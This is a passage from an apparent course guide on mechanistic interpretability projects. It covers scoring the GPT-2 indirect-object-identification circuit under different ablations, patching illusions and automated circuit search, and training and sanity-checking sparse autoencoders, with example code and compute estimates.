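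- **Completeness:** for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit there should be a subset $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so the circuit contains no idle heads.

A completeness test can detect missing components that a faithfulness test misses. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works.

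The published circuit reaches a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 or 13% below the model's 3.56. In the minimality test for head 8.10, the circuit without the other three S-inhibition heads has a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24. This change is 22% of the full model's logit difference, compared with only about 1% for the weakest backup heads.

The circuit does worse on completeness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, but a search for large gaps found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something important. The subsets that revealed this mixed heads from several classes, so they didn't make it obvious which part was missing.

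Faithfulness isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit with 13 heads leaves out all the backup and negative name movers, but its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's. If we judged by faithfulness alone, we would prefer it to the 26-head circuit. Its weakness appears only when we remove random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model.

### One circuit, several scores

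The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the paper's appendix gives the intact circuit a starting value of 2.62, which is only 74% of 3.56. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several ways. Replacing activations with those from a single ABC prompt (resample ablation) gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean. Ablating the circuit's heads only at positions where they have no role gave higher scores than ignoring positions. The circuit's description specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%.

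Mean and resample ablation can give the same circuit different scores. Suppose a head outside the circuit outputs a number $a$, and the logit difference is $4 - a^2$. On the task's prompts $a$ is 0, so the full model's logit difference is 4. On ABC prompts $a$ is 0 or 2 equally often, so mean ablation sets it to 1 and gives a logit difference of 3, a score of 75%. Resample ablation gives 4 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 2, a score of 50%.

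The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues do, gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Averaging the two ratios, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, the ratio can become very large, and Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

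A student can obtain four scores for the 26-head circuit with one short program:

```python
import random, torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

circuit = {(2,2), (4,11), (0,1), (0,10), (3,0), (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9),
           (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10), (9,6), (9,9), (10,0), (10,7), (11,10),
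           (9,0), (9,7), (10,1), (10,2), (10,6), (10,10), (11,2), (11,9)}
names = "Mary John Tom James Dan Martin Amy Paul".split()
text = "When {} and {} went to the store, {} gave a drink to"
n, clean, abc, ids = 100, [], [], []
for k in range(n):
    io, s = random.sample(names, 2)          # right answer, repeated name
    first = (io, s) if k % 2 else (s, io)
    clean.append(text.format(*first, s))
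    abc.append(text.format(*random.sample(names, 3)))
    ids.append([model.to_tokens(" " + x, prepend_bos=False)[0, 0].item()
                for x in (io, s)])
clean, abc, ids = model.to_tokens(clean), model.to_tokens(abc), torch.tensor(ids)

def diff(logits):
    pair = logits[:, -1].gather(1, ids)
    return pair[:, 0] - pair[:, 1]

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(abc)

def run_circuit(method):
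    hooks = []
    for layer in range(12):
        name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.o.hook_in"
        new = cache[name].reshape(n, -1, 12, 64)
        if method == "mean":
            new = new.mean(0, keepdim=True).expand_as(new)
        out = [h for h in range(12) if (layer, h) not in circuit]
        def replace(z, hook, new=new, out=out):
            shape = z.shape
            z = z.reshape(n, -1, 12, 64).clone()
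            z[:, :, out] = new[:, :, out]
            return z.reshape(shape)
        hooks.append((name, replace))
    return diff(model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=hooks))

full = diff(model(clean))
for method in ("mean", "resample"):
    part = run_circuit(method)
    print(method, (part.mean() / full.mean()).item(), (part / full).mean().item())
```

The program uses one template and keeps the circuit's heads at every position, so its result may differ from 87%. The differences between its four numbers are the result to report. Miller and colleagues also found that scores depended on which name came first and rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average. The effect of the number of prompts may partly explain the two values in the original paper.

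Miller and colleagues conclude that there often isn't one correct method, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation over ABC prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, but zero ablation removes it, so a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the heads that make the model output a name at all. A replication should state its ablation value, positions, components and averaging order next to every score, and show how much the score varies between prompts.

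### Patching a single direction

Makelov and colleagues used the same task to test a finer method, which patches only one direction in an activation. They looked for the direction that encodes which name came first by adjusting a candidate direction until patching it shifted the model's prediction as far as possible toward the wrong name.

They applied this to the MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which has little role in the published circuit. Patching the layer's whole activation slightly helped the model (by 8% of the logit difference), but patching the best single direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. They call this an illusion and explain it with a network that has three hidden units:

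$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. If we patch the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the answer exactly as intended, but it does so through the second unit, which the network never uses.

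To detect this, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch along what remains. In GPT-2's MLP layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Values above 100% mean that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.)

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half the logit difference is important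 even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own.

Wu and colleagues also apply the detection test to the third unit, which does carry the signal. By their calculation, it keeps only 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion. But they patch along a vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as patching a direction requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, so we can't use the small network to tell whether the test works.

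A simpler precaution for a term project is to patch the whole component as well. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has almost none, the student needs more evidence before claiming to have found where the model stores a piece of information.

### Automated searches

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and ablates connections one at a time to see which ones matter. It recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Miller and colleagues caution that such comparisons can mislead if the researchers and the algorithm used different ablations. In two toy models with known circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms seemed to make mistakes, but all three made none once the ablations matched.

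Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned the comparison of search methods into a public benchmark, with indirect object identification as one of its four tasks. They define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The extra term can change the score considerably. If the corrupted prompt reverses the right answer, $m(\varnothing)$ is about −3.56. A circuit that leaves the two names level then scores 50%, whereas it would score 0% with the formula that Wang and colleagues use. A logit difference of 3.10 would score 94% instead of 87%.

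The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so no method benefits from a convenient choice of size. Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods either estimate the effects of many patches from gradients or use gradient descent to learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also helped in a competition based on the benchmark.

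These tools find the important heads but don't explain what those heads do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that explanation still largely requires human analysis. A student who runs ACDC and submits the diagram skips the more instructive half of the project. ACDC is more useful as a check on heads the team has already found.

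### A version with about 400 weights

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, October 2025) trains tiny transformers only on this task. Each prompt contains a start marker, two names, one of those names again, and an end marker, where the model must give the name that appeared once. With six names, there are only 60 possible prompts, and every training batch contains all of them.

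The models have eight dimensions, no MLP layers and no layer normalisation. A one-layer model has about 424 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Adhikari used a data-centre GPU, but a model this small should train on a laptop within minutes.

The model gives both names a probability of about 0.5 with one head, but is always right with two. The first head adds about the same amount to the logits of both names in the first clause, and the second raises the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. For example, if the first head adds 3 to each logit, and the second adds 2 to the right name's and subtracts 2 from the wrong one's, the logits are 5 and 1. One head can't easily do both because it has only one output-value matrix.

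A single layer is enough because the repeated name is always in the same position. A head can attend to that position and subtract whatever name is there, without detecting the repetition. Adhikari also describes the second head as shifting its attention to whichever earlier name isn't repeated. But in a one-layer model, the ratio of a head's attention to the two earlier names can't depend on the third name, so this description can hold only for averages over many prompts. A student could check this by printing the attention weights for individual prompts.

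Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one attention head per layer. Removing the first head's influence on the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Removing its influence on the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and removing its influence on the keys lowered it by 27%. This model does pass information from one head to another, as GPT-2 does.

| | GPT-2 small | Minimal model |
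|---|---|---|
| Student trains the model | No | Yes |
| Heads to explain | 26 in the published circuit | 2 |
| Compute | About half an hour per path-patching sweep | Minutes at most per model |
| Main lesson | Tracing a mechanism through a model trained for something else | Explaining every weight of a model |
| Main weakness | Scores depend on the test | Fixed sentence structure and no held-out prompts |

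The minimal model solves an easier problem in a different way, so it doesn't confirm the GPT-2 circuit. It was also tested on its own training prompts, so its perfect accuracy is weak evidence that it learned a general rule. A good extension would be to withhold some pairs of names during training, or vary the position of the repeated name, and see whether two heads are still enough. The minimal model is the better choice for a pair of students or a short project, but it would be too small for a whole term without such an extension.

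### What a team can finish

A team of three can realistically find the main heads in the 72 hours budgeted for replication. That means the name movers, the negative name movers, the S-inhibition heads, and at least some of the heads that detect the repetition. It should aim for the following numbers:

| Measurement | Published value | Reasonable target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.56 | 3.4 to 3.7 on 500 prompts from all templates |
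| Right name above the other | 99.3% | At least 98% |
| Largest direct effects | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 positive, and 10.7, 11.10 negative | The same five heads |
| Name movers' attention to the right name | 0.59 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Fall in logit difference without the name movers | 5% | Much less than their direct contributions suggest |
| Logit difference of the 26-head circuit | 3.10 | No fixed target, but scores under at least two ablations |
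| Largest completeness gap | 3.09 | Optional |

Rediscovering all 26 heads is a poor use of the remaining time, because the last eight have small effects and the cut-off for including them is arbitrary. The team can take the published list and score it instead. Greedy searches for completeness failures depend on random choices, so matching the value of 3.09 isn't a sensible requirement either.

You can also test a prediction based on the circuit in an hour or two. If GPT-2 relies on finding a repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces both names and the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, this happened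 only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

ARENA's public solutions cover much of the search, so the extension should be a larger part of the project. Scoring the circuit under several ablations needs almost no new code. A more ambitious team could look for the same classes of heads in another model. Qwen-2.5 0.5B is a good candidate because it answered 99% of the benchmark's prompts correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-2 small and 71% for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 medium is closer to the original model, and Wang and colleagues did only a preliminary analysis of it. They found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but did not explain what some of them, which attend to neither name, do.

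## Sparse autoencoders on small language models

Superposition mixes many features into fewer dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. A student can train one in an afternoon and find latents that seem to respond to a single topic. Showing that the language model uses these latents is much harder, and several studies since 2025 have weakened the usual evidence.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

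The autoencoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, computes $m$ latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Usually $m$ is several times $d$. Row $j$ of the encoder $W_e$ detects a pattern in $x$, and column $j$ of the decoder $W_d$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

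averaged over many activations. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use one latent for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number in $x$. With $2d$ latents it would then rebuild every activation perfectly without having found anything.

The penalty favours explaining an activation with few latents. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (1, 1). The autoencoder can set the first two latents to 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or the third to 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. This preference can also produce latents that don't match the model's features. If a model represents "red" and "square" separately but they often occur together, the penalty favours a single "red square" latent instead.

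Most training code keeps every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty by halving the latent activations and doubling the decoder weights, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The penalty also makes the latents too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If one latent should have size $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent that should be 2 becomes 1.8, and one that should be 0.1 becomes 0.

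TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders replace the L1 penalty. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the student chooses the sparsity directly. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, passing values above it unchanged and setting all others to zero. Its penalty counts active latents instead of summing their sizes. If the encoder computes 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, an ordinary ReLU keeps the first three values, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first two, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 2.0. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per activation over a batch.

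### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of nonzero latents per token |
| Explained variance | $1 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}x\|^2$ |
| Loss recovered | $(L_{zero} - L_{SAE}) / (L_{zero} - L_{model})$ |
| Dead latents | Share of latents that never activate on a stated number of tokens |

To compute the loss recovered, the student runs the language model three times: unchanged, with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and with zeros in place of $x$. If the losses are 3.3, 3.6 and 10.3 nats respectively, the autoencoder recovers 96% of the loss, but the extra 0.3 nats means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen by a quarter. Students should report the three losses as well as the percentage, because the percentage can be high even when the model's predictions are substantially worse.

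These measures also trade off against each other. A larger $\lambda$ lowers both L0 and explained variance, so a single pair of values is weak evidence that one kind of autoencoder is better than another. A fair comparison requires training several autoencoders of each kind and plotting explained variance against L0.

### The founding experiments

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained their autoencoders on 8 billion of the transformer's MLP activations. The autoencoders ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 latents. The one with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss. It had 168 dead latents, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

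Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the texts and the unit's effect on the logits. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when people look only at the strongest examples.

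Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share is 98% at activations above 5 but only 25% when the latent is barely active, so checking only the strongest activations would make the latent look more specific than it is. Forcing the latent to a high value made the model write Arabic. They also found a matching latent in a second transformer trained from another seed, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

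"Towards Monosemanticity" found no single right number of latents for a sparse autoencoder. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three latents did. One responded mostly to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The paper calls this feature splitting.

At about the same time, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked on Pythia models with several layers. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of the versions with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using text from the Pile. To evaluate the latents, they had a language model write a description of each one from example texts, then predict its activations on new text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between predicted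 and real activations. Latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and principal components.

### Recovering known features

The cheapest project uses artificial data, where the student knows the right answer. The code below adds up random feature directions and trains an autoencoder on the sums:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

d, n, m, lam = 20, 40, 40, 0.05      # dimensions, features, latents, penalty
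features = F.normalize(torch.randn(n, d), dim=1)
W_e = torch.nn.Parameter(F.normalize(torch.randn(m, d), dim=1))
W_d = torch.nn.Parameter(W_e.detach().clone())    # one row per latent
b_e = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(m))
b_d = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(d))
opt = torch.optim.Adam([W_e, W_d, b_e, b_d], lr=1e-3)

for step in range(20_000):
    f = torch.rand(1024, n) * (torch.rand(1024, n) < 0.05)
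    x = f @ features
    z = torch.relu((x - b_d) @ W_e.T + b_e)
    error = ((x - z @ W_d - b_d) ** 2).sum(-1).mean()
    loss = error + lam * z.sum(-1).mean()
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    W_d.data = F.normalize(W_d.data, dim=1)

similarity = (features @ W_d.data.T).max(dim=1).values
print(similarity.mean(), (similarity > 0.9).float().mean())
```

The last lines find the most similar latent for each true feature. The student should repeat the run with penalties from about 0.001 to 1. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment on similar data. Recovery was nearly perfect in a middle range of penalties, provided there were enough latents.

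To use the toy model of superposition instead, the student replaces `features` with the columns of the toy model's trained weight matrix, scaled to length 1 for the comparison. The pentagon is a poor choice for this test because any five evenly spaced directions in a plane come within 36° of every feature, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.81 without any training. In 20 dimensions, the closest of 40 random latents to each feature has an average cosine similarity of just under 0.5, so a score near 1 is evidence that the autoencoder has learned the features.

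A harder version shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three features with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, every type of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

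This autoencoder has only 640,000 weights. Training it on 50 million examples takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or half an hour on the laptop assumed in the grokking section, plus the time to generate the data. A team can reproduce the contrast between TopK and BatchTopK and then look for its cause. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on every example, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

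### Studying a published autoencoder

With SAELens, a student can load a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small and start examining its latents the same day. One widely used set has 24,576 latents per layer of the residual stream. Measuring the three losses on 100,000 tokens takes about 12 minutes on the same laptop.

An autoencoder trained on activations from the older TransformerLens loading path needs centred vectors, so a student who feeds it raw Hugging Face activations will get a worse reconstruction. Explained variance can also mislead, because GPT-2's activations are far larger at the first position than elsewhere. If one token in 128 has a vector 30 times as long as the others, it contributes 88% of the sum of squares, and the explained variance barely reflects how well the other 127 tokens are reconstructed. The student should leave the first position out and say so in the report.

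The project needs a claim about particular latents, such as that one latent detects French text. To test this claim, the student measures how often the text is French when the latent is active, and how often the latent is active when the text is French. To test the latent's effect on the model's output, the student subtracts the latent's value $z_j$ times its direction from the activation and checks whether the model gives French words lower probabilities. The texts that activate a latent can't show this effect, because the latent could reflect a pattern that later layers ignore.

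Studying attention outputs is a good way to connect this work with the earlier projects. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention layers of GPT-2 small. They estimated that at least 90% of its heads have several unrelated roles. The latents suggested that some induction heads need a longer matching passage than others before they respond, and separate tests on the heads confirmed this. They also used latents to examine which signals pass through the indirect object identification circuit. A team that has already found induction heads could repeat the passage-length test, since its result doesn't depend on trusting the autoencoder.

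### Training one on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has a width of 768. An autoencoder with eight times as many latents has 6,144, and its two matrices contain

$$2 \times 768 \times 6{,}144 = 9{,}437{,}184$$

weights, plus about 7,000 biases. This is a small network, but the data are large. At 2 bytes per number, 100 million activations take up

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 154 \text{ GB}.$$

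The team has to stream the activations. GPT-2 processes a batch of texts, and the program puts the activations into a buffer, draws random training batches from it, and refills it when it is half empty. A buffer of one million activations takes 1.5 GB. The batches are drawn at random because neighbouring tokens come from the same text, and a batch from a single text would bias the autoencoder towards that text's topic.

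Training takes about $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations for the autoencoder, plus $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ to run the first six layers of GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each of their autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The sizes of those autoencoders imply a speed of roughly $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. At that rate, the GPT-2 run would take about five minutes. Small matrices, data loading and evaluation will slow it down, so one GPU hour per run is a safer estimate. Twenty runs would then take at most 20 GPU hours. A single run on the laptop would take about 40 hours.

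Running GPT-2 takes more than half of the computation, so the team should train several autoencoders at once on one stream of activations. This saves time and guarantees that each autoencoder gets the same data in the same order.

An early test with no sparsity penalty ($\lambda = 0$) catches many bugs. The explained variance should come close to 1, because 6,144 latents are more than enough to copy 768 numbers. The team then raises the penalty until L0 falls to a few dozen.

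Bricken and colleagues used 80 times as many activations and found that more data made latents sharper, so a student's latents will probably be less clean. In an independent replication published as a comment on their paper, Neel Nanda also found many interpretable latents in another one-layer model. But more than half of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret.

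### Why good scores prove little

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had no measure of an autoencoder's quality comparable to an ordinary test loss. Later work shows that several substitute measures give high scores even when the autoencoder can't have found anything the language model learned.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the model's width and kept 32 active. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores stayed near chance in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

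A random network can produce such results because it still passes on information about its input. If " Paris" always enters as the same vector, some direction in a later layer will respond to " Paris" even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues showed that most latents in the random models were of this kind by calculating the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. A latent that gives 90% of its activation to one token and 10% to another has an entropy of 0.33, while one that spreads it evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones.

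Trained and randomized models are easier to tell apart when they are small. The descriptions scored lower on the random version of the 70-million-parameter model than on the trained one. Bricken and colleagues also found a difference between a trained one-layer model and a version with shuffled weights, where the only latents they could interpret were those for single tokens. A student working on GPT-2 small may therefore see a difference between the trained and randomized models, but would still need to measure it.

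The random seed also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with different seeds and 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had 131,000 latents. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others, and some of these had clear meanings.

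Agreement between features learned from different seeds depends on the type of autoencoder. In GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders had reported over 90% agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes its training as robust to the seed. But runs with similar losses can learn different latents, so a second run with the same explained variance doesn't show that the features are stable.

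Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they can span the same subspace across seeds. Suppose a model represents something as a point in a plane. One seed might place three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, yet both sets describe the whole plane. This supports the claim that the autoencoder found something real, but it doesn't show that each latent is a feature.

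### Random directions and simple rivals

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how well an autoencoder does when part of it stays random. In one baseline they never trained the decoder, and in another they never trained the encoder's directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, the averages over three seeds were:

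| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for fully trained ones.

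The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. No single baseline comes close on every row, and the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30. The soft-frozen version also isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, the small gaps show that a score of 0.7 on one of these tests is weak evidence without a baseline.

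Practical tests have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on latents with ordinary ones when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods didn't reliably improve its performance. In Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar data, mentioned earlier, the task was to detect harmful intent in prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that the latents did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

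Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined several such tests in one benchmark, *SAEBench*. It includes concept detection, knowledge removal, and feature absorption, in which a specific latent such as "lion" replaces a general one such as "starts with L" on the word they share. They found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably improve results on the practical tests.

Proponents can fairly reply that most of these findings concern the measurements. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say that they haven't shown autoencoders to be useless. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the classifier comparison, calls it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions, as long as people don't assume that current ones are good. Some apparent defects may also be real features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*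 (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which look like failures of sparsity. Some track a token's position in the text, a property every token has.

Whether an autoencoder is useful also depends on what people want from it. Labelled examples are the direct way to train a classifier for one known concept. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, as it did with the base64 latents. Classification tests don't measure this advantage, but it is also hard to turn into a number that a student could aim for.

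### Controls a student can run

**Random weights.** The team shuffles the entries of every weight matrix in GPT-2, which preserves the distribution of the weights, and trains another autoencoder on the shuffled model with the same settings. It then compares the two autoencoders on explained variance, entropy over tokens and human ratings. Loss recovered isn't useful here because the shuffled model predicts badly with or without the autoencoder. The team should report whether it also shuffled the token embeddings, since intact embeddings still contain learned information.

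A second seed should change only the autoencoder's starting weights. With 6,144 latents per run, the table of similarities between the two sets has 38 million entries and fits easily in memory. Matching each latent to its closest counterpart is simpler than pairing them one-to-one, and Paulo and Belrose found that the choice makes little difference to the result.

To test a "French" latent, the student compares it with a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on all 768 numbers of the activation, trained on the same labelled examples. The student has to choose the best latent on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another. If all 6,144 latents guessed at random on 100 balanced examples, the best would still be right almost 70% of the time on the examples used to choose it, because each latent's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the highest of 6,144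 lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

**Blind labelling.** One student draws 50 live latents at random from the trained model and 50 from the shuffled one, then mixes them. A second student describes each latent after reading ten texts that cover its whole range of activation. A third gets the description and 20 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and tries to pick out that half. Describing and picking each take about five minutes per latent, so the test takes about 17 person-hours. If accuracy varies between latents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the smallest difference in average accuracy between the two groups that the team could distinguish from chance is about 6 points.

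A frozen decoder is cheaper still. In the code above, removing `W_d` from the optimiser's list is enough.

### Common failures

Dead latents make an autoencoder effectively smaller than its latent count suggests. A run with 6,144 latents of which 60% are dead has only about 2,460 working latents, so comparing it with a published 6,144-latent autoencoder would be misleading. Dead latents often result from a sparsity penalty or learning rate that is too high. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The number of latents that appear dead also depends on how many tokens the student checks. A latent that is active on one token in a million has a 90% chance of appearing dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

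A student can detect shrinkage by finding the constant multiple of $\hat{x} - b_d$ that best fits $x - b_d$. If the best constant is 1.1, the reconstructions are about 10% too small. Shrinkage lowers the explained variance even when the directions are right, so an L1 autoencoder can look worse than a TopK one that found the same features.

The most tempting mistake is to report only the latents that are easy to interpret. If a fifth of 6,144 latents have an obvious meaning, the student has more than 1,200 good examples to choose from, even though most latents don't have one. The report should give the result for a random sample, including the latents nobody could explain, and keep hand-picked examples separate.

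### Replication or open question

| | Artificial data | Published autoencoder | New autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Minutes to about an hour per run on a laptop | Under an hour for the basic measures on a laptop | Up to 20 GPU hours with controls |
| Right answer known | Yes | No | No |
| Number to reach | Similarity near 1 in a middle range of penalties | The losses and L0 published with it | No single value |
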